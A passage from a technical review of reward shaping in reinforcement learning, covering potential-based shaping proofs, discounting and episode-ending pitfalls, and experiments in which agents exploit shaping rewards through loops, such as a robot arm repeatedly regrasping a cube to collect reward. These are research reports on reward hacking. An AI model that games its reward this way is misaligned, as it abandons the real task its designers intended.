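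This happens partly because agents learn from nearby rewards first. Laud and DeJong varied how often a simulated walker received its shaping reward. It reached a distance of 11 metres after 1,400 episodes with a reward at every action, 4,500 with a reward every fifteen actions, and 7,000 with no shaping. A nearby bonus likewise shapes behaviour long before the agent can reliably estimate the goal's value. Knox and Stone found a related problem in algorithms that mostly update their estimates for states near the agent. Praise had raised the estimated value of familiar states, while distant ones still had their starting value of zero, so the agent kept returning to where it had been. These agents took 272 steps on average to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 93 for agents that updated every state equally.

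### Tasks that are meant to repeat

A positive reward cycle is a fault only if the task is supposed to end. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot earns reward for hopping forward, and the episode stops when it gets into a bad pose. A long episode is a success there, as it is when an agent balances a pole on a cart or patrols a building. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small tests for algorithms that learn from rewards or demonstrations, isolates this difference in a task with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode. If every step gives a reward of 1, it should alternate for as long as possible, and if every step gives -1, it should leave at once. An algorithm with a built-in bias towards long episodes appears to work well on the first version but fails on the second.

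Knox and Stone used this to repair their grid task. They sent the robot back to the start each time it reached the goal, without ending the task, so that it could keep earning praise. Success had fallen as γ rose towards 1 when the task ended at the goal, but in the continuing version the agents with γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success. Going to the goal and starting again had become a positive reward cycle that the trainers wanted.

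## Shaping rewards that cannot pay for a loop, and the limits of that guarantee

The bicycle circled because its designers rewarded it for approaching the goal and charged it nothing for moving away. Ng, Harada and Russell turned the obvious repair, a charge for the way back, into a general rule. If Φ(s) is the potential of state s, an agent that moves from s to s′ receives the shaping reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

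They proved that R + F then has exactly the same best policies as R, whatever potentials the designer chose. They also proved that no other reward for moving between states, apart from a simple rescaling of R, has this property in every environment.

In Klassen's chain of squares, each move has a reward of −1, and a bonus of 3 for moving right made every round trip add 1 to the return. Suppose the designer replaces the bonus with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 for the four squares before the goal, with γ = 1. A step right between these squares still gives −1 + 3 = 2, but a step left now gives −1 − 3 = −4, so a round trip totals −2, the same as with no shaping. Under a cap of 1,000 steps, 498 round trips now subtract 996 from the return instead of adding 498.

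### Why the best policy stays the same

Suppose an episode passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_N. The discounted shaping rewards add up to

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every potential between the two ends appears once with a plus and once with a minus, at the same discount, so only the ends survive:

total shaping = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

(This sum counts the first reward in full. The calculations in the previous section discounted it once, which multiplies everything by γ and changes no comparison.)

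The agent cannot affect Φ(s₀), because it does not choose where it starts. In a task that never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the final state's potential to zero. In both cases, shaping adds the same total, −Φ(s₀), to every policy's return, so the ranking of policies does not change.

Klassen's slides prove the same thing one step at a time. Let Q*(s, a) be the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. These values satisfy the Bellman equation, in which E stands for the average over whatever might happen next:

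Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. Then add γΦ(s′) inside the brackets and take it away again inside the maximum:

Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The middle of the bracket now contains F. If Q̂ stands for Q* − Φ, the line reads

Q̂(s, a) = E[R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)]

This is the Bellman equation for the shaped task. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q̂ must be the shaped task's true values. Shaping subtracts the same Φ(s) from the value of every action in state s, so the best action stays the same. It also subtracts Φ(s) from the value of any fixed policy, so a policy that falls 0.01 short of the best return on the shaped task also falls 0.01 short on the real one.

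### Some loops still bring in reward

Bahrpeyma points out that a loop of k steps that starts and ends at s earns −(1 − γᵏ)Φ(s) in shaping reward. This is a small penalty if the potential is positive, but a bonus if it is negative. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that a loop earns no shaping reward, although people sometimes read it that way.

In an extreme case, Φ is −100 everywhere except at the end of the task, where it is 0. At γ = 0.99, every step before the last gives a shaping reward of 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1, so every loop is a positive reward cycle in the strict sense. The step that ends the episode gives 100, which equals the discounted value of an endless stream of 1s, so the agent loses nothing by finishing. Shaping subtracts (1 − γᵏ)Φ(s) from both sides of the condition for a profitable loop, L > (1 − γᵏ)V, so it doesn't change whether the condition holds.

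Negative potentials are common. In one of Klassen's grid examples, the potential is minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8 because a move succeeds about 80% of the time. With negative potentials, the guarantee depends on the agent receiving the large reward at the end and having learned that it is there.

### What the converse rules out

Ng, Harada and Russell state the necessity half of the theorem for a designer who assumes nothing further about the environment. For any shaping reward that is not potential-based, someone can construct an environment in which it changes the best policy, but it may still be harmless in the designer's actual environment. For example, if a single corridor leads past the coffee machine to the office, a one-time bonus for coffee does not change the best route.

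*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes every change to the rewards that keeps the same best actions in a fixed environment. The designer can assign any target value to each state, as long as the new reward plus the discounted target of the next state equals the current state's target for each of the best actions and is lower for every other action. The new reward can otherwise be completely different from the old one. But a designer has to know the best actions to check this condition, and the agent is being trained to find them. A designer can use a difference of potentials without knowing the best actions.

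*ViStep-RL* contains a second converse, which concerns loops directly and has a much shorter proof. It covers rewards F(φ, ψ) that depend only on the agent's progress before a step, φ, and after it, ψ, both between 0 and 1. Such a reward is loop-neutral if its undiscounted sum is zero around every closed sequence of progress levels. The converse is that every loop-neutral reward has the form F(φ, ψ) = h(ψ) − h(φ) for some function h.

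If F has that form, the sum around a loop cancels just as before. For the other direction, define h(x) as the reward for jumping from 0 to x, and look at three loops:

- Staying at 0 is a loop, so F(0, 0) = 0.
- Going from 0 to x and back must sum to zero, so the way back pays −h(x).
- Going from 0 to φ, then to ψ, then back to 0 gives h(φ) + F(φ, ψ) − h(ψ) = 0, and rearranging this gives the result.

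The bicycle's reward fails at the second loop. Designers can still choose any function for h. With h(x) = x², for example, moving from 0.8 to 1 earns a reward of 0.36, while moving from 0 to 0.2 earns only 0.04. The theorem doesn't cover one-time bonuses, because such a bonus depends on whether the agent has already received it as well as on the agent's progress.

### Leaving out the discount factor

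A designer who thinks of shaping as rewarding the change in potential may well write Φ(s′) − Φ(s) and leave out γ. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the agent steps from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1, then back.

| Shaping reward | Step up | Step back, discounted | Total for the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | 1 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |

With the plain difference, the penalty for the step back is as large as the reward for the step up, but it comes one step later and so is discounted more. Repeating this loop forever gives a discounted return of about 0.50, which is more than the return from finishing if the goal is far enough away or its reward is small enough.

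The plain difference equals the correct form plus (1 − γ)Φ(s′). Dropping γ therefore adds a small reward on every step for being in a state with high potential, which is the reward for waiting described in the previous section. Devlin and Kudenko (2012) specify in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* that the γ in the shaping reward must be the one the learning algorithm uses. When γ = 1, the two forms are the same. *ViStep-RL* sums undiscounted rewards over a limited number of steps, so its plain difference is correct.

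### Where the episode stops

The total shaping over an episode includes γᴺΦ(s_N), and the agent's choices affect where the episode ends. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped return is 1,000γ for the first ending and 100 + 10γ for the second, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward whenever γ is above about 0.10.

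Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step. That doesn't work, because the states just before the two endings can differ in potential by as much. The potential has to be zero at every state where an episode stops. A nonzero value does no harm, at least without discounting, if every episode is sure to reach a goal and all the goals have the same potential. That is why Klassen's chain can have a potential of 9 at its goal.

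An episode cap adds endings that the designer may not have considered. Suppose the goal correctly has potential 0, the square beside it has potential 9, moves carry no penalty, γ = 1 and the goal reward is 5. An agent that walks to the goal gains 9 in shaping on the way, loses it on the last step and ends with 5, while an agent that waits beside the goal until the cap keeps its 9. Waiting gives a higher return than reaching the goal whenever the goal reward is under 9, even though every shaping reward is potential-based.

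Discounting weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. With γ = 0.99 and a cap of 100 steps, the waiting agent still passes up any goal reward below about 3.4. With a cap of 1,000 steps, what it keeps by waiting is worth less than 0.001.

Grześ's rule also fixes this. When the cap ends an episode, the designer sets the last state's potential to zero, so the waiting agent loses its 9. The same square can still have a potential of 9 in episodes that pass through it.

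### Potentials that change and rewards that get altered

The original proof assumes a fixed potential, but an algorithm that learns the potential keeps revising it. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the sum still cancels if the algorithm uses the value each state had when the agent arrived there:

F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t)

Here the agent reached s at time t and s′ at time t′. Suppose the agent enters a state with potential 1, and the algorithm then lowers that potential to 0.2. The shaping reward should still subtract 1 when the agent leaves. If it subtracts only 0.2, the agent gains 0.8 just by entering and leaving the state.

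Devlin and Kudenko proved that the agent can converge before the potential does, contrary to what some researchers had believed, and demonstrated this with random potentials that never converge. Bahrpeyma cautions that when the potential depends on the agent's own estimates, the guarantee applies to a larger process whose state includes those estimates, and does not automatically carry over to the original task. Later work showed that at least one scheme for turning advice into a changing potential can alter the best policy.

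Deep learning adds another problem because many methods keep a replay buffer, a store of past steps from which the algorithm learns repeatedly, and the shaping rewards in it come from old versions of the potential. If the algorithm updates Φ(s′) in a stored step but leaves the old Φ(s), the terms no longer cancel and the guarantee fails. If it updates both, each step has a valid shaping reward for the current potential, but the values the agent is trying to learn shift with every revision. If it keeps both old numbers, it preserves the reward the agent really received, but trains on a mixture of many potentials. Bahrpeyma found no controlled study of which choice does least harm.

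Pipelines may also rescale rewards during training. Bahrpeyma notes that this can change the relative size of the task reward and the shaping reward. Rescaling can also stop the shaping rewards around a loop from cancelling. If the scale halves between a step forward and the step back, the agent gains 1 and loses 0.5. The scale usually settles, so this gain fades, but the gain from clipping is permanent. If every reward is clipped to between −1 and 1, an agent that takes two steps forward worth 1 each and then a fall worth −2 loses only 1 for the fall, so it gains 1 each time round the loop.

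### How much this kind of shaping can help

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) compares two agents that learn a table of action values. One receives shaping rewards and starts with, for example, all values at zero. The other receives no shaping rewards, but starts with each action's value set to the potential of its state. Wiewiora proved that if the two agents have the same experiences, they make identical changes to their tables.

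To see why, suppose a step leads from a state with potential 0 to one with potential 1 and brings no task reward, with γ = 0.99 and a learning rate of 0.5. The shaped agent receives 0.99 and raises its estimate by half of that, or 0.495. The other agent receives nothing, but it starts with a value of 1 for the next state, so it also raises its estimate by half of 0.99. The proof extends this to every later update by induction.

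The tables always differ by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so an agent that chooses by comparing actions behaves identically in both versions. This includes the standard methods that usually take the best action and sometimes explore. For such agents, potential-based shaping is an initial guess about how good each state is. It helps as much as a good guess would, and experience gradually replaces it. The ideal potential is the true value of each state, but a designer who knew those values would have little need to train an agent. With that potential, the best actions have a value of exactly 0 in the shaped task and all other actions have negative values.

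Wiewiora cites results showing that when an agent has to find a goal, starting values that are too low can make the search time grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. The growth is only polynomial if the values are too high and actions have predictable outcomes.

The potential of −100 therefore amounts to starting with a value of −100 for every action. The value of an action rises towards −99 once the agent has tried it, which makes it look better than any untried action. An agent that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value then keeps repeating actions it has already tried, and it may circle for a long time even though circling is not the best policy. A potential of +100 has the opposite effect, because each action the agent tries looks worse than the ones it has not, although in theory neither potential changes the best policy.

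Agents built on neural networks have no table of values to initialize, and Wiewiora expected that shaping might still give them a benefit beyond that of setting initial values. Devlin and Kudenko showed that the equivalence between shaping and setting initial values also fails when the potential changes during learning, since initial values cannot account for later changes. Bahrpeyma warns against assuming the equivalence for neural networks.

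Suppose a training method scores whole episodes by their undiscounted total reward. If all attempts start in the same state and the potential is zero at every ending, shaping adds the same number to each attempt's score. *Tev* reports a case in which 192 attempts all scored 0. With this shaping, the attempts in each group would still have had equal scores, leaving the method nothing to learn from. *ViStep-RL* avoids this by not setting the final potential to zero, so that an unfinished attempt keeps credit for its progress, and by scoring individual actions. But that makes progress part of the objective, so the theorem no longer guarantees that shaping preserves the original one.

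### Simpler safeguards

Designers often use cruder rules that are easier to write. Giving each bonus only once removes the incentive to loop but can still change which policy is best, as it did for the agents that made a detour for extra keys.

A designer can calculate how much task return shaping might sacrifice if the total shaping reward is bounded. If the discounted shaping rewards in an episode always add up to something between 0 and C, the policy that is best for R + F gives up at most C of the task return, because the bonuses could not make up for a larger loss. In the office task, one-time bonuses of 0.1 for coffee and 0.1 for mail make C at most 0.2. The 27-step route returns 0.76 on the task reward, so the best shaped policy must return at least 0.56, which means reaching the office by step 57. This limit is loose, but it ensures that the best shaped policy still completes the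 task. It no longer ensures this if the bonuses can add up to more than the goal reward.

*ViStep-RL* also limits the total, but its main reward is for progress. A finished episode without errors receives 1, and an unfinished one receives at most 1 minus the share for the final answer, which is 0.8 with five equal subgoals. An average of 0.95 then implies that the agent finishes at least 75% of its episodes. Although a finished episode without errors always scores higher than an unfinished one, a policy that finishes more often can still have a lower average. A policy that always completes four subgoals but never the fifth averages 0.8, while one that completes all five in 70% of episodes and none in the rest averages 0.7.

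The designer can also subtract the bonuses by the end of the episode. Bahrpeyma describes a general version, Generalized Reward Matching, which preserves the best policies in tasks that end. The subtraction must fully cancel the bonuses in every episode, after accounting for discounting. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for coffee at step 9 requires a penalty of about 0.12 at step 27, because the later penalty counts for less. If the penalty is only 0.1, the agent keeps a small net gain and has a small reason to put off finishing. *ELLA* doesn't meet this requirement because it subtracts bonuses only after a success.

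| Safeguard | Can a loop collect more? | Effect on the best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of potentials, zero at every ending | Never enough to beat finishing, unless the task reward already made looping better | None, in any environment |
| Each bonus paid once | No, if the state records it | Can change it, at a cost of at most the sum of the bonuses |
| Total limited to C | Yes, until it reaches the limit | Can change it, at a cost of at most C |
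| Everything taken back with interest by the end | Yes, but the agent repays it | None, in tasks that end |

Subtracting the bonuses at the end of the episode works less well in practice than the table suggests. The agent receives the bonuses long before they are subtracted, and until it has learned about the subtraction, the loop seems to increase its total reward. A difference of potentials avoids this delay because it penalizes the agent as soon as it steps back.

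### Hand-designed and learned potentials

The proof does not depend on where Φ came from, so the best policy stays the same whether a person writes Φ, an algorithm learns it, or someone draws it at random. A designer can therefore remove the coffee loop without any learning. For example, the potential can be 0.1 for each item the agent is holding. Picking up the coffee then adds 0.099 to the reward. Stepping off the coffee square and back on subtracts 0.001 a step, because the agent still holds the coffee and gains nothing by returning. Delivery subtracts 0.2, and the 27-step episode returns 0.76, the same as without shaping.

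The designer may still choose the wrong subtasks or the wrong size of reward for each. With a potential, a bad choice slows training but does not change which policy is best. A hand-written potential that stays fixed during training also falls under the simplest version of the theorem. The designer only has to handle γ and episode endings correctly and make sure the rest of the training pipeline doesn't alter the result.

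Learning the potential saves the designer from having to guess it. *Online learning of shaping rewards in reinforcement learning* (Grześ and Kudenko, 2010) presented an early method for learning it while the agent trains. A natural target is the value of each state, which many agents estimate anyway. But the designer must still make sure the potential is zero where episodes end, and each update to the potential raises the problems of timing and stored data. If the potential comes from the agent's own value estimates, those estimates also affect the rewards from which the agent learns them.

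The potential-based form does limit the effect of errors, whatever their source. *ViStep-RL* shows that if each potential is wrong by at most ε, the undiscounted shaping total for an episode of any length is wrong by at most 2ε. If the agent is instead rewarded at every step for its current level of progress, the error can reach ε times the number of steps.

An algorithm that learns an unrestricted reward lacks this protection, and most of the functions that Knox and Stone fitted to people's key presses contained positive reward cycles. Even a learned potential needs checking. Bahrpeyma discusses a 2026 method in which a vision-language model supplies preferences, an algorithm fits a potential to them, and the system recomputes its stored rewards after each revision. The method's developers appeal to Devlin and Kudenko's proof, but Bahrpeyma could not confirm that it applies, because the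 published description does not make clear whether the system updates both potentials in a stored step or only one.

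## Controlled experiments with hand-designed shaping rewards

Some researchers have trained the same agent on the same task with and without a hand-designed reward, or with two versions of it, to trace differences in behaviour to the reward. Nearly all measured how well or how quickly the agent did the task. Few looked for cycles directly, so most evidence about cycles comes from learning curves, episode lengths and occasional descriptions of what an agent did.

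### A bonus for heading towards the goal

*Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) recreates the bicycle's problem on a 20-by-20 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and receives a reward only when it reaches the bottom right corner. A hand-written bonus adds 1 for every move right or down, from any square. An episode ends at the goal or after 10,000 steps. The researchers did 50 training runs of 100 episodes each, with γ = 0.99.

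Every move the bonus rewards brings the agent closer to the goal, but the agent can earn more by never reaching it. The direct route takes 38 moves, and the bonuses along it have a discounted total of about 32. Moving right and left forever earns a bonus every second step, for a discounted total of about 50. If the agent also gets the bonus for pushing against the right-hand wall, as the rule implies, it can earn 1 on every step, for a discounted total of 100. Adding a goal reward of 1 does not change which behavior earns the most.

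The agent that received the bonus directly got worse with more training. An agent given the same advice converted into a potential learned much faster than one given no advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues inferred from the learning curves that the first agent had found a positive reward cycle, without counting its repeated moves. The inference is fairly safe, because looping was the best policy under this reward and slow learning would not explain why the agent got worse.

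A person could have removed this loop without a learning algorithm by writing the potential directly as Φ = x + y, which rises by 1 with each move right or down. In a footnote, the researchers explain that they left this useful comparison out of their results to save space and because it relies on knowledge about positions, whereas the bonus relies on knowledge about moves. They add that the hand-written potential does better early in training, since the agent doesn't have to learn it.

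Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, compared two hand-designed shaping rewards that use the same information. Their agent has to cross a 9-by-9 grid through a single gap in a wall or a line of lava. It sees only a small area around itself, and an episode lasts at most 324 steps. One shaping reward is potential-based and uses the distance to the goal. The other rewards the agent for getting closer but doesn't penalize it for moving away, as in the bicycle example.

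In 20 runs with the second version, no agent learned the task. The likely reason is that an agent can earn more by moving back and forth between two neighbouring squares than by reaching the goal. Each round trip takes six actions, because the agent has to turn round, and repeating it forever is worth about 2, while reaching the goal is worth less than 1. People wrote both rewards, so any difference in results between the two versions is due to the form of the rewards.

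### The same kind of bonus on a task that should last

Harutyunyan and colleagues also tested a direct bonus on cart-pole, where the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent received a bonus of 0.1 for pushing the cart towards the side the pole was leaning. An episode ended when the pole fell or after 10,000 steps, so longer episodes were better. The table gives the average number of steps per episode over the last tenth of training, first with the best γ for each method and then with γ = 0.8 for all of them.

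| Extra reward | Best γ for each | γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,115 | 5,115 |
| Bonus paid directly | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Bonus used as the potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Hand-written potential from the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| Potential learned from the bonus | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The direct bonus helped at both settings. In this task, an agent that repeats a rewarded movement also keeps the pole up. The bonus still changes the best policy slightly, because a perfectly upright pole earns nothing extra, which gives the agent a reason to let it lean. Episode length was measured directly, but it is also the score, so it can't show whether the agent was looping for reward.

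The potentials were more sensitive to γ than the theory might suggest. With γ = 0.8, two of the three did worse than no shaping. With the best γ, the hand-written angle potential's final performance was within about 1% of the learned one's, although the learned one reached that level sooner.

### Learning a potential from hand-written advice

The last row of the table is the remedy that Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed, now known as dynamic potential-based advice. A person writes a bonus A(s, a) for taking action a in state s. While the agent learns the task, an algorithm learns a second set of values, Φ(s, a), which estimate the discounted total of −A that the agent will collect from then on. The shaping reward is

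F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

where a′ is the agent's next action. Once the estimates settle, Φ(s, a) equals −A(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) on average, so F equals A(s, a). The agent then receives the bonus the person wrote, in the form of a difference of potentials.

There is reason to doubt this, because the same bonus made looping the best policy when the agent received it directly. An ordinary potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, but this one depends on the action, so it subtracts a different amount from each. The agent has to add that amount back before it compares actions. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that this amount was the starting potential, Φ₀(s, a), so an agent that started with every potential at zero could skip the correction.

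Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error. The discounted shaping rewards sum to −Φ₀(s, a) only for the first state and action the agent visits in training. From any later time t, they sum to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the estimate at that time, which is no longer zero.

The problem appears in the square just above the goal in the 20-by-20 grid. If the goal reward is 1, moving down earns 1 plus the bonus and ends the episode. Pushing right against the wall earns only the bonus but leaves the agent in place, so it can collect the bonus again.

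| | Move down to the goal | Push the wall forever |
|---|---|---|
| Value with shaping | 2 | 100 |
| Settled Φ(s, a) | −1 | −100 |
| Sum of the two | 1 | 0 |

The sums are the correct values for the task, and the sum is higher for the goal. But an agent that skips the correction compares 2 with 100 and pushes the wall. By this calculation, the method should eventually fail on the 20-by-20 grid as well. It sped up learning there in both the original experiment and Behboudian and colleagues' replication, probably because training stopped before the values had settled.

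Behboudian and colleagues exposed the flaw on a grid of four squares, with a cap of 100 steps and advice that rewarded moves away from the goal. Bad advice should slow learning, but a method that preserves the best policy should recover from it. Dynamic potential-based advice did not recover, even when they raised the initial exploration rate from 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5. Adding Φₜ back fixed the problem. They measured steps per episode, not loops, but an agent can't take many steps on four squares without revisiting one.

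When the advice was good, the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Rewarding good moves makes the potentials more and more negative during training. The agent's values still reflect rewards calculated from earlier, less negative potentials, so adding the latest potential subtracts too much, most of all from the actions the advice recommended.

Their alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its action values, Q, from the task reward only. It learns Φ separately and uses it to bias its choice of action, picking the one with the highest

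Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. The agent may follow bad advice for a while, but the advice never enters the values it learns for the task. PIES found the best policy in the four-square grid despite bad advice. With good advice, it sped up learning slightly on that grid and more clearly on the 20-by-20 grid and cart-pole. These results are also measured in steps per episode.

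Behboudian and colleagues chose C to suit the quality of the advice, so the bias in the four-square grid faded over 5 episodes when the advice was bad and over 50 when it was good. Someone who doesn't know how good their advice is would have to guess C. PIES would still reach the best policy eventually, but a wrong guess could use up much of the time the advice was supposed to save.

### Subtasks that the agent can undo

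In *Good Robot!*, Hundt, Killeen and colleagues (2019) observed a loop like the one in the grid, but caused by subtask rewards instead of a bonus for moves. They trained a simulated robot arm to stack four cubes or line them up in a row. Their simplest reward gave 1 for each successful grasp or placement and 0.1 for each push, with no limit on repeats. A placement counted as successful if it made the stack higher or the row longer, so the arm could lift the top cube off a stack, put it back and collect 2 each time.

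In one case, the arm kept grasping the same object and placing it back in the same spot. It succeeded in 99% of its grasps but completed none of its trials, even though the researchers reset the scene by hand. In the best case with this reward, the arm completed 13% of its trials and needed 200 or more actions for each, compared with the 6 actions a stack takes if nothing goes wrong.

The researchers then gave no reward for any action that reduced the height of the stack or the length of the row. The success rate rose to 94%, and a trial took about 22 actions. When they also scaled each reward by how much of the stack or row was complete, the arm succeeded in 97% of trials with about 20 actions. All three rewards were designed by hand, and a fairly small change was enough to make a mostly useless agent effective.

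Withholding the reward does not remove the loop entirely. The arm earns nothing for lifting the top cube off, but it can still earn 1 for putting it back. Fetching a new cube and placing it earns 2 for the same number of actions, so building is now the better choice. The method also resets the scene during training when the arm reverses its progress, so the arm cannot redo the placement. Some of the improvement may come from these resets. Hundt and colleagues measured actions per trial. They described the loop from watching the arm but did not report how often it occurred.

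### Subgoal rewards of equal size

A subtask reward can also slow learning without causing a loop. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) used a line of 60 states, with the agent starting at the left end and the goal at the right. The simplest reward they tested for this task gave 1 at the goal and −1 on every other step. They then made every third state a subgoal and gave each of the 19 subgoals a reward of −0.7, slightly above the usual −1.

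The agent learned more slowly with these subgoals than with the goal-only reward. Sowerby and colleagues said it wasn't obvious how to choose the size of the subgoal reward, and their value of −0.7 is close to the limit set by the loop condition. At their γ of 0.95, if the value were a few hundredths higher, an agent at the first subgoal would do best by stepping off it and back on forever. This loop loses reward on every step, so it isn't a positive reward cycle. It would still lose slightly less than the long walk to the goal, because the agent discounts a reward more than 50 steps away to almost nothing.

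This is consistent with their own measure, the lowest discount factor at which the intended policy is still clearly the best. With equal subgoal rewards, that limit was 0.951, almost exactly the discount factor the agent was using. They then used linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to choose a separate reward for each subgoal. The resulting rewards increased closer to the goal and lowered the limit to 0.823, and the agent learned significantly faster than with equal rewards.

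The linear program needs the correct action in every state as input. A designer who is training an agent to find those actions can't run it, but can still adopt the idea of making later subgoals worth more. The experiment counted the steps on which the agent preferred the correct action, but did not measure episode length or looping.

### One-time bonuses or an easier environment

*Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, which described the agent that picked up an axe and then stood still, compared shaping the reward with shaping the environment. Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues gave agents a reward of 100 for completing a task. The one-time reward added 1 when an agent picked up a resource it needed. The distance reward also added 1 for the pick-up, but on every step it subtracted 0.01 for each square between the agent and its next subgoal.

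As an alternative, the researchers made the environment easier early in training. In the hunting task, for example, some deer walked towards the agent. Once it had caught them, only deer that ran away were left. The researchers tested all the agents in the original environments, with ten random seeds and 100 test layouts per task. Agents trained in the easier environments did better on every task, most clearly in hunting and in a factory task where the agent combines wood and metal to make an axe.

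In one sample episode, an agent picked up the metal, then repeatedly dropped it and picked it up again until its 100 steps ran out, even though only the first pick-up earned a bonus. The researchers attribute this loop to the biased reward. But they also describe a penalty of 100 for dropping a resource, so the loop should have earned a very low total reward. The agent more likely never learned what to do with the metal. This is also a single episode, and the comparison measured only the share of tasks that agents solved.

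The experiment supports the claim that making the early steps easier can work better than rewarding them. It doesn't show that human design was the problem, because the easier environments were also designed by hand. One version of environment shaping even kept the reward of 1 for picking up a resource.

### Does loop-proof shaping help on harder tasks?

A shaping reward computed as a difference of potentials can fail even when the potential is perfect. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* tested this on a 25-by-25 grid, using each state's true value as its potential. An agent whose action values started at 1 or −1 had not settled on a good route after 100,000 steps, because the actions it had not yet tried looked too good or too bad. An agent that started at 0 learned quickly but took a long time to become steady, and moving the starting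 value by 0.01 fixed this. The experiment measured average episode length, which shows the delays but not what the agents did during them.

The choice of potential matters too. In the lava task, Khabibullaev and Dandekar found that a potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning, while one based on straight-line distance made no clear difference to learning speed and more than doubled deaths in the lava early in training. Both potentials were negative until the episode ended, when they had to be zero, so stepping into the lava halfway along the route brought a shaping reward of about 0.5, compared with about 0.12 for the best step towards the goal. This advantage cancels out over a whole episode, but the agent's value estimates don't yet reflect that at the start of training.

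Even with the shortest-path potential, some of their agents got stuck in loops in the wall task when they could see only a 5-by-5 area, and those runs never learned. The negative potential gave the agent a small reward for standing still, so the researchers raised the potential until the agent was penalized for standing still, but the loops remained. An agent that moves in loops is therefore not necessarily doing so for the reward.

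Results on robots are mixed. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion*, Jeon, Heim and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated humanoid to run. They added three hand-written terms for upright posture, body height and leg position, either as direct rewards or as differences of potentials. Over ten runs each, the potential-based version reached a slightly higher return on the original rewards slightly sooner, and its results varied about half as much from run to run.

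The bigger difference appeared when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of each term from a tenth to ten times its tuned value. With large direct rewards, the robot ran worse in order to collect them, especially the one for staying upright. Changing the weights of the potential-based terms had much less effect. But they had to leave γ out of the shaping reward because training was unstable with it, so they lost the formal guarantee. They did not measure looping.

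*Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (Lee, Hong and Agrawal, 2024) reports a much broader test, on 29 simulated robot tasks with five random seeds each. Each task came with a heuristic, a carefully hand-written reward meant to guide the agent. The scores in the table measure performance on the task reward, averaged over the middle half of the runs. A score of 0 matches random actions, and 1 matches an agent trained on the heuristic alone.

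| Training reward | Score |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.17 |
| Heuristic only | 0.98 |
| Task reward plus heuristic | 0.84 |
| Task reward plus potential-based heuristic | 0.02 |
| Constrained heuristic (HEPO) | 1.13 |

The potential-based version did no better than the task reward alone, and agents that maximised only the hand-written heuristic did very well. These results count against the idea that an unrestricted hand-designed reward usually ruins behaviour. They are weaker evidence against potential-based shaping, because Lee and colleagues used the heuristic itself as the potential. At least one of these heuristics included a penalty for the robot's actions, which is a poor measure of how close the robot is to success. A potential designed for the purpose might have done better.

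*RECREG* (2026), a paper on safe reinforcement learning, reports a similar but smaller result. In one of its grid worlds, potential-based shaping computed automatically from a reward machine led one algorithm to learn a worse policy and another to settle on the safest behaviour, which earned no reward.

Lee and colleagues' own method, heuristic-enhanced policy optimisation (HEPO), leaves the hand-written heuristic reward unchanged. It trains one policy on the heuristic alone, as a baseline to beat, and a second on the heuristic plus the task reward. The algorithm increases the weight on the task reward if the second policy does worse at the task than the first, and decreases it if the second does better.

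Twelve graduate students also quickly wrote rewards for a task in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. Agents trained on these rewards alone scored 0.44, compared with 0.94 for HEPO and 0 for the potential-based version. HEPO did better with nine of the twelve rewards, and no method learned anything useful from the other three. Two of those three had the wrong sign on the distance term, so they rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet.

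Lee and colleagues reported task performance and did not look for loops. HEPO might not help much against a severe loop. If the policy trained on the heuristic circles forever, it scores zero on a sparse task reward, and a second policy that also circles forever gets the same score. Nothing then makes the algorithm put more weight on finishing the task.

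## Experiments that learn the order of subtasks

A designer can also help an agent without rewarding subtasks, by giving it a record of which ones it has done and which come next. This is usually done with a reward machine, which a person can write or an algorithm can infer. Most experiments with learned reward machines change both what the agent remembers and what it is rewarded for, so they do not isolate the effect of the reward.

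### A reward machine for coffee and mail

The machine for the office task has five states. In each state, a labelled square either moves the machine to another state or leaves it in the same one.

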